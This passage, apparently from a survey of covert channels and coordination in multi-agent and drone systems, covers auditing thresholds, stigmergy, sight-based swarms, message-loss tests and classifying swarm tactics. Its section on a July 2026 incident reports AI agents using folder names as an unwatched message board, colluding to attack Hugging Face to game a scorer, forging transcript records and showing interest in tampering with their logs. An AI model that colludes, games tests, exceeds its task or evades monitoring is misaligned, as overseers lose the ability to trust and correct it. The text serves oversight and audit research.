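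- If the rate may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, the system should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible.

The last two thresholds overlap, so a channel can be slow enough to accept and still fast enough to warrant auditing. The reason for auditing is that slowing a channel down often slows the system for legitimate users too, whereas the Department believed administrators could audit it without affecting performance.

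*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (National Computer Security Center, 1993) sets out a procedure for handling covert channels. Analysts identify the channels, for example by listing the resources that programs share, and determine the highest rate each could reach. They then eliminate each channel, limit its rate or audit its use, and document that they have done so. Under the guide's definition, what counts as covert depends on the security policy. If the policy forbids all communication between two programs, any flow of information between them is covert. If it allows communication in one direction, some of those flows are legitimate. Likewise, an agent's turn that shows a teammate where to search would be covert only if the operator's rules forbade the teammate to have that information.

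The entropy of a learned agent's actions limits how much information they can carry, so it can serve as the maximum rate. A robot that makes ten decisions a second stays below 1 bit per second if each decision has less than 0.1 bits of entropy. If it chooses between one usual action and one alternative, it can take the alternative only about once in 77 decisions. This limit is strict, and many policies trained with a bonus for varied actions would exceed it.

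The thresholds themselves do not transfer well to teams of agents. The Department chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and its concern was the leak of classified information. Agents can coordinate over much slower channels. One bit is enough to tell a teammate which half of the moor to search, and at 1 bit per second that takes one second. To set a limit for a team, the operator would have to consider how many bits the unwanted coordination requires and how soon the agents would need them.

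Masking might work better for learned policies than it did for operating systems. The overseer could supply and record the random numbers that a policy uses to choose its actions, and later rerun the policy with the same numbers and observations. Each step would then have only one correct action. If the agent chose actions to send a message instead of using the supplied numbers, its actions would sometimes differ from those in the rerun. The policy would keep its randomness, so its performance would not suffer. But the overseer would need a copy of the policy and a complete record of the agent's observations, and the check would not detect information about those observations that the agent revealed by following its policy correctly.

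## Coordination through marks left in a shared environment

Teammates can respond to a drone's turn only if they see it, but a mark on a shared map remains after the drone has gone, so agents that never meet can still coordinate through it. Stigmergy is coordination through marks or other changes that agents leave in a shared environment. The usual example is an ant trail. Ants deposit pheromone, a scented chemical, as they walk. Other ants tend to follow the stronger scent and add to it, while the scent on unused trails evaporates.

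Learned agents can steer others through such marks alone. In *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Pitteri, Guizzo and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 ants that followed fixed rules and added 30 agents trained to make them form trails. The agents could influence the ants only by depositing pheromone. The researchers used a score that has a maximum of 0 and usually exceeds −1.6 when trails form. The ants averaged −5.99 by themselves and −1.43 with the learned agents. The agents deposited more pheromone than the ants did, so the researchers also tested adding 30 ordinary ants that deposited as much as the agents. The score was then −3.63, and the ants gathered in clusters. The trails therefore depended on where the learned agents walked. Of the ten training runs, seven produced policies that worked this well, two produced policies that sometimes failed,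 and one produced a policy that formed no trails.

The pheromone carried no record of who had left it, so the ants could not have treated the learned agents' marks differently from their own.

### Marks that fade

A digital pheromone is a number stored for a place on a map. Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, update this number at each time step with the formula

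ρ(t+1) = (1 − α)ρ(t) + β,

where ρ is the value at that place, α is the share that decays per step, and β is the amount that a new visit adds.

Suppose robots arrive one at a time at a fork with two passages. Each robot takes the passage with the lower value, or the left one if the values are equal. The decay rate is 0.3, and β for each passage is 1 if a robot enters it and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Values the robot reads (left, right) | Choice | Values afterwards (left, right) |
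|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | Robot A goes left | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | Robot B goes right | 0.7, 1 |
| 3 | 0.7, 1 | Robot C goes left | 1.49, 0.7 |

C's left value of 1.49 is the 0.49 remaining from A's visit plus the 1 that C added. C never saw A or B, but it took the passage that had been empty for longer. Without decay, C would have read 1 for both passages and could not have told which one a robot had used more recently.

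These marks repel other robots, whereas an ant trail attracts other ants. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) uses repelling marks to arrange simulated drones into a picture, with rules that are hand-written rather than learned. Each drone claims a position in the picture and keeps renewing its claim. If the drone crashes, its claim fades and another drone can take the position without any report of the crash. At normal difficulty, the swarm restored the picture in 96 to 100 per cent of runs after losing half its drones without warning. An auditor of this swarm would have to look for missing renewals as well as new claims, because the drones respond to both.

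### Learned robots in a narrow tunnel

Aina and Ha tested digital pheromones on a task in which simulated robots easily block one another. The robots had to fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel and bring them home. Each robot could move in four directions or stop, but could not enter an occupied cell. It received a few facts about itself, such as its position and number of collisions, and could read the map in nearby cells. As the robot moved, the program automatically added the robot's position, whether it was carrying a pellet and what it was doing to the map.

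Each robot learned its own policy, but all shared the rewards for collecting and delivering pellets. For larger teams, the researchers trained two robots first, fixed their policies, then added and trained new robots one at a time. They compared the resulting teams with teams trained by six other methods, three of which appear below. Independent Q-learning trains each robot separately to estimate the value of its actions. MAPPO, like MADDPG, uses information about the whole team during training. The figures are pellets delivered per test run.

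| Robots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and staged training | 46 | 87 | 102 | 115 | 114 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| Independent Q-learning | 43 | 63 | 99 | 73 | 79 | 43 | 32 | 35 |
| MAPPO | 43 | 99 | 92 | 57 | 21 | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| MADDPG | 33 | 33 | 17 | 28 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Teams with the map kept working as they grew, while teams without it jammed. But even with the map, eight robots delivered slightly fewer pellets than four did. The teams avoided jams partly by leaving some robots idle, including two in one team of five. They also tended to form two lanes, one for robots entering the tunnel and one for robots carrying pellets home.

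A separate comparison, with up to five robots, added first the map and then the staged training. The map improved results for teams of three and four, but teams of five could still get stuck until the researchers added staged training. They did not test staged training without the map, so it is unclear how much the marks contributed in the largest teams.

The map also showed the robots how crowded the tunnel was, calculated as the number of robots inside divided by its length. Aina and Ha consider this a key reason the larger teams succeeded, because it let robots wait at home when the tunnel was full. The designers supplied this measure, which an ant's scent mark doesn't provide, and the robots learned how to use it.

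The map is a known channel because the designers built it and decided what it would contain. An overseer could log every entry, which robot caused it, and which robots could read it. The entries would have to be saved as they are made, since the values fade. For physical robots, Aina and Ha suggest keeping the map on servers or using projected codes or radio tags. Entries on a server would be easy to log, though an overseer could not tell from the log alone why a robot stayed at home.

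### The July 2026 message board

Agents can also leave marks in places that nobody intended for coordination. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents running on its language models. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same store of software packages. An agent could create a folder there, and others could read the folder's name.

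According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used folder names to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. OpenAI set the period they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report.

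OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in May. One agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package store asking others to upload it. Agents that came across such notes began to leave their own. OpenAI also found that some agents had first written notes as a memory aid or to test a system, and that other agents had inferred from these notes that they were not alone. Those first notes were cues, and later ones written for other agents were closer to signals. OpenAI says that training reinforced the use of these improvised channels, and believes the behaviour grew out of training with an official tool for working together.

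The main July board started with one agent's request for help on a task it could not solve. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon developed conventions, including a prefix that kept messages at the top of the folder list, personal mailboxes, and the words HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared work. The folder names, like pheromone, did not prove who had left them. After cases of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so others could check their signatures.

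The posts changed what agents did. On 11 July, one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 to more than 90 per cent. In a smaller case, an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

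### What the investigators could reconstruct

Unlike pheromone, the messages did not fade. OpenAI gave METR 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. From these, METR identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. It also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. To check coverage, the investigators searched the transcripts for the actions that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. With both sets of records, they could often follow a message from its writer to a reader and see what the reader did next.

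Some of the record was missing or unreliable:

- Agents also used outside services and other parts of the package store to communicate. METR thinks these carried a small minority of the traffic.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.
- At least 96 transcripts contained forged records of commands or their results. All the forgeries METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones.
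- There was far too much text for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. They made errors, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR could not exclude the possibility that the model had misled it.

The number of messages is therefore more certain than any account of what the agents were trying to achieve.

According to both reports, impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI had never seen a correct solution to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the code that was supposed to prove a successful break-in. OpenAI's scorer did not check how a code was obtained, but the agents assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way.

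METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The evidence favours METR's ranking, but only modestly. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent, but METR did not check the classifications closely and notes that the two motives were often hard to separate.

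On either account, this was collusion, because the agents were cooperating to pass a test by means their instructions ruled out. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Unwatched channels and hidden contents

Nobody at OpenAI was reading the July board while the attack took place. Its messages were full of abbreviations and often hard to follow, but the investigators could read most of them once they had the entries. Staff had noticed earlier boards, including one that an internal team saw an agent using in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents using the package store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of this communication at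 the time.

Hanabi players that use hat coding present the opposite problem, because their channel is watched but its contents are hidden.

More logging solves the problem of unwatched channels, but it doesn't reveal hidden contents in messages the overseer already has. To find an unwatched channel, an overseer has to identify the places where one agent can leave something that another can find. Finding hidden contents requires testing how agents respond to the messages or using a detector for hidden codes.

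The July agents tried to deceive the scorer. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to hide from people, though its searches could have missed stronger ones. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what such agents would write on a board they knew people were reading. If an overseer began to read the board and penalised agents for their posts, some might learn to hide their meaning.

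### The shared-resource matrix

In 1983, the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer proposed the shared-resource matrix, a systematic way to look for unwatched channels. Each row is a property of a shared resource, and each column is an operation. The analyst enters M where an operation modifies the property and R where it reveals something about the property. A property with both letters in its row is a possible channel if one party can perform the modifying operation and another can perform the revealing one.

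Suppose the three drones searching the moor also share a charging station with two charger slots. Their radio divides each second into ten transmission slots, and a drone listens for a free one before sending a report.

| | Fly | Mark a map tile | Dock to charge | Send a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | M, R | | M | |
| Map tiles | R | M | | |
| Charger slots | | | M, R | |
| Transmission slots | | | | M, R |

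A flying drone changes its own position, sees nearby drones and consults the map. A drone that docks takes up a charger slot and finds out whether the other slot is free. All four rows contain both letters, so the operator has four possible channels besides the words of the reports.

Auditing the drones already requires records such as their tracks, the map's history and the times of their reports, which cover three of the four rows. If the drones kept their map by broadcasting copies to one another, as Horaira's drones do with their claims, a full radio log would already contain the marks, and jamming would stop new ones from spreading. The charger slots need a separate log of arrivals, departures and failed attempts to dock. Drones would use the chargers too rarely to pass on much information, though a single bit can be enough. The times of the reports matter because a drone's choice among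 ten free transmission slots can carry up to 3.3 bits, regardless of the report's content.

The matrix can also reveal indirect channels. Suppose B and another drone from the base occupy both charger slots. A tries to dock, finds no room and circles overhead. C cannot see the charger but can see A, so it learns that the charger is full. In the table, docking has an R in the charger row and an M in the position row, so information about the charger can reach any drone that observes positions. Kemmerer's method follows such links until it finds no new ones.

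An entry in the matrix shows that a channel is possible, but the analyst still has to find out whether the agents use it. For OpenAI's test, the matrix would have needed a row for folder names in the package store, with an M for creating a folder and an R for listing the folders. That row would have shown that the board was possible before any agent posted a message. But the agents later gained access to the internet and other people's accounts, so they could perform operations that no designer had given them. Each new operation would have needed its own column, which the operator could have added only after learning that the agents could perform it.

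## Drone swarms that fly without radio

Jamming would stop the three drones searching the moor from sending reports, but they could still see one another. Engineers have started to build swarms that coordinate by sight, partly because radio is easy to disrupt. Some of these swarms have flown, so the evidence no longer comes only from simulation.

### What a jammer takes away

In *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, Lourenço and Grilo (2025) calculate what is left of a jammed link with the Shannon–Hartley theorem,

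C = B log₂(1 + S / (J + N)),

where C is the channel capacity in bits per second, B the bandwidth, S the strength of the signal on arrival, J that of the jamming and N that of the background noise. Their simulated links have a bandwidth of 20 megahertz. If the signal is 100,000 times as strong as the noise, such a link can carry about 332 million bits per second. If jamming then arrives 1,000 times as strong as the signal, the capacity drops to about 29,000 bits per second. In theory that is plenty for "sector clear", but only a radio with suitable coding could get near it. An ordinary one would probably lose the link.

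Satellite navigation and the operator's commands also arrive by radio, often on other frequencies, so the swarm may or may not lose them too. Without navigation, a drone may see its teammates but not know which sector it is in, and without a command link it cannot receive an order to return. Jamming also stops reports from reaching the overseer at the base, which interrupts the message log just as the drones begin to depend on other ways to coordinate.

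Designers can try to keep the radio link working despite jamming. Lourenço and Grilo simulated four drones whose antennas received very little from one chosen direction, and each drone pointed that direction at the jammer. A search program then looked for positions that gave the drones the best links with one another. An observer might mistake such a swarm's movements for a signal, when the drones were only moving to improve reception.

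Drones in a swarm can coordinate without radio by watching one another with cameras or laser scanners, though trees and walls can block their view. Designers can give the drones gestures to recognize, or the drones can learn to respond to one another's ordinary flight.

### An alphabet of nine shapes

Rey, Moras and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Swarm sign language*. Working mainly at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, they designed a backup language for drones whose radio has failed. The sender flies one of nine flat shapes, including a square, a spiral, a star and a heart. The shape's size and the direction it faces can add details. In their example, a square means "take the corridor", its size means "the second one", and its direction means "on the right". A gesture lasts 3 to 12 seconds.

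The receiver is meant to work in two stages. First, existing software estimates the sender's position and orientation from a camera image, 30 times a second. A decoder, which is a neural network, then looks at the last 12 seconds of these estimates and answers four questions:

- Which shape did the sender fly, if any?
- Which moments belonged to the gesture?
- How large was it?
- Which way did it face?

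The second answer matters because drones also move between gestures, and no signal marks the start of a gesture. Rey and colleagues trained the decoder on 100,000 simulated flights, with gestures placed between stretches of random movement. They added errors to imitate imprecise flying and camera errors in measuring the drone's position.

On new simulated flights, the decoder's F1 score was 91 out of 100 for identifying the shape and 94 for marking which moments belonged to it. F1 combines how often the decoder is right when it names a shape with how many examples of that shape it finds. The decoder misjudged size by about 6 centimetres on average. Half of its direction estimates were within 6 degrees, but some large errors raised the average error to 13 degrees. It sometimes confused squares with triangles when it had seen only two sides. Stars were difficult because a drone cannot make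 so many sharp turns quickly unless the star is small, and the camera's errors easily obscure a small shape.

In the flight experiment, one drone flew 88 gestures in a space of 4 by 4 by 2.5 metres while a motion-capture system recorded its position. The researchers added artificial errors to the recording to imitate a camera, then ran the decoder on it. The decoder scored 92 for shape and 87 for timing, compared with 97 for both on the same gestures flown perfectly in simulation, so imprecise flying made it harder to tell where a gesture started and stopped. No drone in these tests has yet read another's gestures by camera.

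These gestures were also the easier ones to decode. Each lasted at least 7.2 seconds and measured at least 0.4 metres, because shorter or smaller gestures had been less reliable in simulation. The decoder still worked when its 12-second window was 3 seconds early or late. When the window was off by 6 seconds, the decoder's score for shape fell to between 73 and 82, and at 9 seconds it fell to about 12. A receiver would therefore have to run the decoder every few seconds. Rey and colleagues have not yet tested the whole system live, with a moving receiver, changing light and a busy background.

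### Bits per gesture

If all nine shapes are equally common, a gesture carries log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Size and direction add more, depending on how finely the receiver can distinguish them. In the flight recordings, when the gesture was in the middle of the window, the decoder's estimate of direction was always within 30 degrees, so it could tell apart six directions along three perpendicular axes. Its average error in size was 8 centimetres, which would usually be accurate enough to distinguish sizes of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 metre. Nine shapes, three sizes and six directions give 162 possible gestures, or about 7.3 bits.

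| | 3-second gesture | 7.2-second gesture | 12-second gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1.1 bits per second | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Shape, three sizes, six directions | 2.4 bits per second | 1.0 | 0.61 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that the decoder makes no mistakes and that there are no pauses between gestures. The test drone hovered for six seconds before and after every gesture and made other movements in between. Its 88 gestures in almost 30 minutes come to about 0.16 bits per second, counting only the gestures' shapes.

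Even the badly jammed radio link above could in theory carry thousands of times more data than gestures can. But one gesture is enough to send a teammate to one of nine sectors, and few search teams need new instructions every second. The bigger drawback is probably the sender's time, since a drone isn't searching during the ten seconds it spends flying a heart-shaped path.

### Following an unidentified leader

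The five drones in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) use no gestures. One drone, the leader, carries a list of points to visit. The four followers have no information about the destination or which drone is leading. Each drone has a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and reflective tape that helps the others recognise it at up to about 10 metres.

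The leader used a conventional route planner, and only the followers learned. They trained for a total of 500 million steps across 512 parallel simulations with randomly placed pillars. The reward encouraged each follower to stay at least 1.6 metres from its neighbours and within 2 metres of the group's centre. It also encouraged followers to keep clear of obstacles, fly level at the leader's altitude and keep other drones in view. Followers received no reward for approaching the destination.

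The leader's knowledge still spreads to the followers through its movement. When the leader moves a metre ahead, the centre of the five drones shifts by 20 centimetres. If this leaves a follower more than 2 metres from the centre, the follower loses reward until it catches up, which moves the centre further still. Choi and colleagues deliberately left out a common flocking rule, matching the direction of one's neighbours. Under that rule, the followers would mostly have matched one another, and the leader's turns would have had less effect.

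The researchers also trained teams with one part of the reward removed, to see what each part contributed. Followers trained without the reward for staying together hovered where they had started while the leader flew off. Without the reward for stable flight, the swarm succeeded in only 3 to 11 per cent of trials, because followers drifted up or down until they could no longer see one another.

Each success rate below comes from 100 simulated trials. A trial failed if any drone crashed or if every follower lost sight of the leader.

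| Obstacles | Five drones | Eleven drones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% |
| Pillars with gaps of at least 10 metres | 99% | 70% |
| Pillars with gaps of at least 5 metres | 97% | 46% |

The larger swarm used the policy trained with five drones. The lidar covers only 7 degrees below the horizontal, so the drones stay at similar heights and the swarm grows wider instead of taller. With eleven drones it was about 4.6 metres across, which left little room in a 5-metre gap. Five drones also had trouble in a realistic simulated forest, succeeding in 72 per cent of trials. Three other controllers that need no messages succeeded in between 5 and 31 per cent of trials there.

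Choi and colleagues then flew five real drones at two indoor and three outdoor sites, including a patch of low trees. The drones used no satellite navigation, exchanged no messages and did all their computing on board. They report one flight per site, all without a collision. These flights show that the method can work outside a simulator, but five are too few to show how often it fails. A swarm that succeeded only 55 per cent of the time would still have a 1 in 20 chance of five successes in a row. The real swarm also spread out more than five drones did in simulation, with an average radius of 2.3 to 2.9 metres compared with 1.4 to 1.6, so the simulated success rates may not apply to it.

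Swarms had flown by sight alone before. Choi and colleagues cite outdoor flights by three drones with cameras and by four drones that recognised one another by ultraviolet light in a forest. In the newer flights, the followers use a policy they learned by trial and error. Military use is harder to judge. The coloured wings of the Russian V2U drones suggest that they coordinate by sight, but the evidence is a news report rather than a measurement of how well they work without radio.

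### What a monitor could read

The gestures are signals in the strict sense, because Rey and colleagues designed both the shapes and the response to them. The convention is also written down, so an overseer who has the list of shapes and meanings can run the decoder on a recording of the flight and get a log much like a radio log, with some misread entries. Without the meanings, the overseer could still count the gestures and see which drone made them.

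In the lidar swarm, the followers learned to respond to the leader's movement. This movement is a cue, because the leader flies the path set by its planner whether or not other drones are observing it. Unlike gestures, the flight has no separate messages and no list of meanings. If a swarm used both methods, a complete log of its gestures would omit everything the followers learned from the leader's path.

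An overseer who has the drones' policies can still run the listening test on the positions that a follower sees, but the test would not identify the leader, because followers respond to all their neighbours in the same way. To find the leader, the overseer could rerun a simulated flight several times, changing the stored waypoints in a different drone each time. Only a change to the leader's waypoints would send the whole swarm somewhere else.

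### Cutting the link as an audit

In a simulator, an overseer can remove a team's messages and measure how much the team's performance drops. The size of the drop suggests how much the team relied on its messages, but the remaining performance could come from agents coordinating by sight or working well alone. To distinguish these, the overseer also has to hide the agents from one another.

Suppose the overseer does this with the search drones and records the average time they take to find the walker.

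| | Drones can see one another | Drones cannot see one another |
|---|---|---|
| Messages get through | 20 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Messages removed | 23 minutes | 40 minutes |

Removing the messages adds 3 minutes when the drones can see one another and 14 minutes when they cannot. Sight and messages partly replace each other, so a test that removed only one of them would underestimate both. Without messages, seeing one another saves the drones 17 minutes. The policies stay fixed throughout, so the drones were already using both channels and did not learn a new one when the messages were removed.

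A team's success can be a poor measure of its coordination, as *UC-PSRO* (2026) shows. In its simulations, swarms had to reach an objective at the same time, against an opponent. Some swarms were trained with increasing message loss, and in testing they succeeded more often as more messages were lost. The paper tentatively suggests that this training made each agent more decisive and less dependent on the others, which happened to suit the task. It proposes measuring coordination directly by checking how close together the agents arrive.

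Training with missing messages does not always help. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), teams trained with 80 per cent of their messages missing sometimes did worse than teams trained with 20 per cent missing, apparently because too few messages got through for them to learn to cooperate.

### Learned teams under message loss

Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the broader tests of message loss in *MUTE*. They trained teams on ten simulated tasks, mostly battles in the video game StarCraft II, and then dropped between 10 and 100 per cent of the teams' messages. Their own method, MUTE, first trains a team with unlimited messages. It then estimates how much the team's expected reward would fall if a given message reached nobody, and trains the agents to stop sending the messages that matter least. An extra training term keeps each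 agent's behaviour close to what it was before.

In one battle with ten units on each side, the MUTE team still won about 90 per cent of games when nearly 80 per cent of its messages were lost. In this and several other tasks, the performance of teams trained by other methods often collapsed once they lost more than 20 or 30 per cent of their messages. The MUTE team was sending only about 2 per cent of the possible messages by then, so there were few that could be lost.

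A team that sends few messages can still depend heavily on them. In a task called Hallway Group, seven agents in two groups walk down corridors of different lengths, and each sees only its own position. All the members of a group must reach the end at the same moment, one group after the other. The MUTE team sent about a tenth of the possible messages and won every game when all of those messages arrived. It did very badly as messages went missing. The area under its curve of win rate against message loss was 0.16, compared with 0.81 in the ten-unit battle. A jammer could therefore do more damage by blocking a few short messages in Hallway Group than by blocking many in the battle.

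The MUTE team scored 0.61 in a simulated road junction, although the cars there could not see one another either. Zuo and colleagues note that the task rewards learned rules about right of way. Such rules would still work under jamming because they require no information during the drive, like the fixed angles from which Grupen and colleagues' pursuers attack. A team that keeps working without messages may therefore have no other channel.

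Other teams lose performance more gradually. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), the success rate of four simulated robots fell smoothly as message loss increased, although they had never trained with missing messages. Each robot kept replanning a short way ahead, so it could use whatever messages arrived. In a sample run with 95 per cent of messages missing, only one robot finished.

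### Why zeros can mislead

A neural network always needs an input, so an experimenter who deletes a message has to put something in its place. Experimenters usually use zero, but a receiver may not treat zero as silence. If a team has learned to send 0 for "nothing found" and 1 for "walker found", a row of zeros repeats the report "nothing found". If the team's messages never come near zero, the zeros are an unfamiliar input, and the receiver may fail for that reason alone, as Lowe and colleagues warn.

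In their mathematical analysis in *MUTE*, Zuo and colleagues treat a removed message as a row of zeros. Their training also pushes unimportant messages towards zero, so their agents get used to such inputs, while agents from most of the other methods have less practice with them. If the tests also replaced lost messages with zeros, part of MUTE's advantage in the comparison may have come from this familiarity.

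Replacing messages with zeros can also make them look less important than they are. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), a pair of agents on a small grid succeeded in 89.4 per cent of games with their own messages and 88.6 per cent when every message was 0. But 0 was one of the messages the pair already used, and the receiving agent moved right 38 per cent of the time after it. The test therefore replaced their varied messages with one real message, repeated. The paper presents the drop as confirmation that the agents used their messages, but it would take roughly 12,000 games in each condition to distinguish a difference of 0.8 points from chance. The agents could see the whole grid, so they may have had little to tell each other.

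Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026), in *Latent Telepathy*, used a better set of substitutes. In their simulation, a stationary scout could see which of two corridors contained a hazard, and a second robot, the navigator, had to choose a corridor without seeing it. The scout sent 64 numbers that summarised its camera image. With these messages, the trained navigators chose the safe corridor every time. The researchers then replaced the messages in four ways:

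- They set the summary to zero.
- They set the entire message to zero, including the scout's position.
- They sent a real message from a different simulated world.
- They sent random numbers of about the same size as the real ones.

Under every substitution, navigators were right between 41 and 56 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The message from another world is the most informative of the four because it looks just like the messages in training but describes the wrong corridors, so an unfamiliar input cannot explain the failure. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) uses a related check, in which agents navigating mazes receive one another's messages in shuffled order.

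In that version of *Latent Telepathy*, the part of the navigator that chose the corridor received only the message, so it had nothing else to rely on. In a simpler version on a grid, the navigator could also use its own view, and 2 of the 12 successful policies still succeeded when messages were corrupted. They had learned to look into a corridor and turn back if it was blocked. This made their trips longer, which revealed the strategy when the success rate alone would not have.

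Wang, Zheng and Wu also trained new navigators without messages, and these never did better than chance. The scout stood still, so the navigator could learn nothing from its position. A moving scout might have revealed the answer through its movements, and an audit of a real swarm would have to account for that.

### The limits of jamming

A jammer can seriously harm a swarm that learned to depend on its messages, at least in simulation. It has much less to attack in a swarm like Choi and colleagues', which exchanges no messages and doesn't use satellite navigation. An opponent would have to interfere with that swarm's lidar or physically separate the drones to disrupt it. Thick forest alone did some of this in simulation. For swarms between these extremes, the effect of jamming depends on how the team trained, what its members can see and which messages get through. The flights tested coordination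 in radio silence, and the studies of message loss deleted messages in software. None of them exposed a learned swarm to a working jammer, which might also affect its navigation or electronics.

The leader's waypoints are stored on board before the flight, so jamming cannot change its route, but the operator cannot change it either without a command link. Choi and colleagues point out that new instructions would have to reach only the leader, since the other drones follow it. A radio link to the leader would let the operator redirect or recall the swarm, but that link could be jammed.

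## Inferring a swarm's coordination from its tracks

Whether jamming a swarm makes sense depends on how the swarm coordinates, and a defender may have only radar tracks to work that out from. Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* that defenders may need to know how attackers coordinate before they can choose a response. In *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to recognise an attacking swarm's tactics from its members' positions and velocities alone.

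### Two attributes and four tactics

The researchers simulated engagements on a flat surface between ten attackers and ten unarmed defenders, whose job was to make the attackers manoeuvre. Each defender flew in a straight line at 5 to 40 per cent of the attackers' top speed, and an attacker destroyed any defender that came within its range.

The attackers' tactics combined two attributes, proportional navigation and communication, each either on or off. An attacker using proportional navigation heads for the point where its path and its target's should meet. Otherwise, it heads for the target's current position and usually ends up chasing from behind. Attackers that communicate divide the defenders among themselves, while those that don't each go for the nearest defender, so several may chase the same one.

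| | Heads for the target's current position | Heads for the meeting point |
|---|---|---|
| Each attacker takes the nearest defender | Greedy | Greedy+ |
| Attackers divide the defenders | Auction | Auction+ |

Suppose attackers A and B start at 0 and 1 on a line, two defenders hover at 2 and 5, and each attacker stops when it reaches its target. Under Greedy, both attackers go to the defender at 2, which is the nearest to each of them. Auction takes the defenders in turn and assigns each one the closest attacker that is still free. The defender at 2 gets B and the defender at 5 gets A, so A's track runs past 2 and ends at 5.

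An observer cannot tell these tactics apart on a line until A reaches 2, because both attackers move right in either case. The difference often shows sooner on a plane. If the second defender hovered 5 units north of A instead, A would head towards the first defender under Greedy and north under Auction.

The paper's pseudocode for Greedy differs slightly from the version above. It assigns each defender its closest attacker, so in this example B would get both defenders and A none. But the paper's written description and its account of the simulated attacks fit the version above.

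### Accuracy, noise and swarm size

The researchers simulated 4,800 engagements, 1,200 for each tactic, and kept a quarter of them for testing. The networks received the attackers' tracks but not the defenders'. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

The networks identified the tactic with 90 to 97 per cent accuracy from only 20 time steps, apart from one design that did worse. An average engagement lasted 133 steps, and the attackers needed about 10 to reach full speed, so the networks could identify a tactic early. Waiting for 58 steps improved accuracy by less than 4 per cent, if at all. A random forest, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, reached 84 per cent.

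Velocity mattered far more than position. The networks did just as well when the researchers removed the positions, probably because an attacker's heading already indicates which defender it is targeting.

Peltier and colleagues added random errors to the tracks to imitate imperfect radar. At the highest level, which they call 50 per cent noise, a typical velocity error was half the attackers' top speed, and a typical position error was about a third of the starting distance between the two sides. Accuracy was still about 80 per cent, but these networks were given 58 time steps instead of 20.

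Noise affected the navigation label much more than the communication label. A different target can send an attacker in a completely different direction, but aiming ahead of a target changes the heading only a little. For an attacker at full speed, the angle δ between the two headings satisfies

sin δ = (v_d / v_a) sin β,

where v_d and v_a are the speeds of the defender and the attacker, and β is the angle between the defender's course and the line from the defender to the attacker. Since the defenders flew at no more than 0.4 times the attackers' speed, δ could not exceed 24 degrees. They also flew roughly towards the attackers, which limited δ to about 16 degrees at the start.

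The 80 per cent figure applies to a network trained on tracks as noisy as the ones it is tested on. In a follow-up, *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2025) explain that the earlier noise test used 51 networks, one for each noise level. When they tested a single network at every level, training it on very noisy tracks led to more mistakes on clean ones. Training on a mixture of noise levels improved results at most levels.

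The original study also simulated 25, 50, 75 and 100 drones on each side. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose, since a larger swarm gives the network more tracks. However, the researchers generated separate data for each size. A network trained on ten attackers would need further adjustments before it could classify a hundred.

### What the simulation left out

All the attackers in an engagement used the same tactic from start to finish. The networks received complete tracks, with each drone's identity preserved even after paths crossed. Peltier and colleagues expect real tactics to be more complex, with attackers that switch tactics or split into groups. They considered using data from a real swarm contest between US military academies, but the data covered only about ten engagements, and these included vehicle failures and communication problems.

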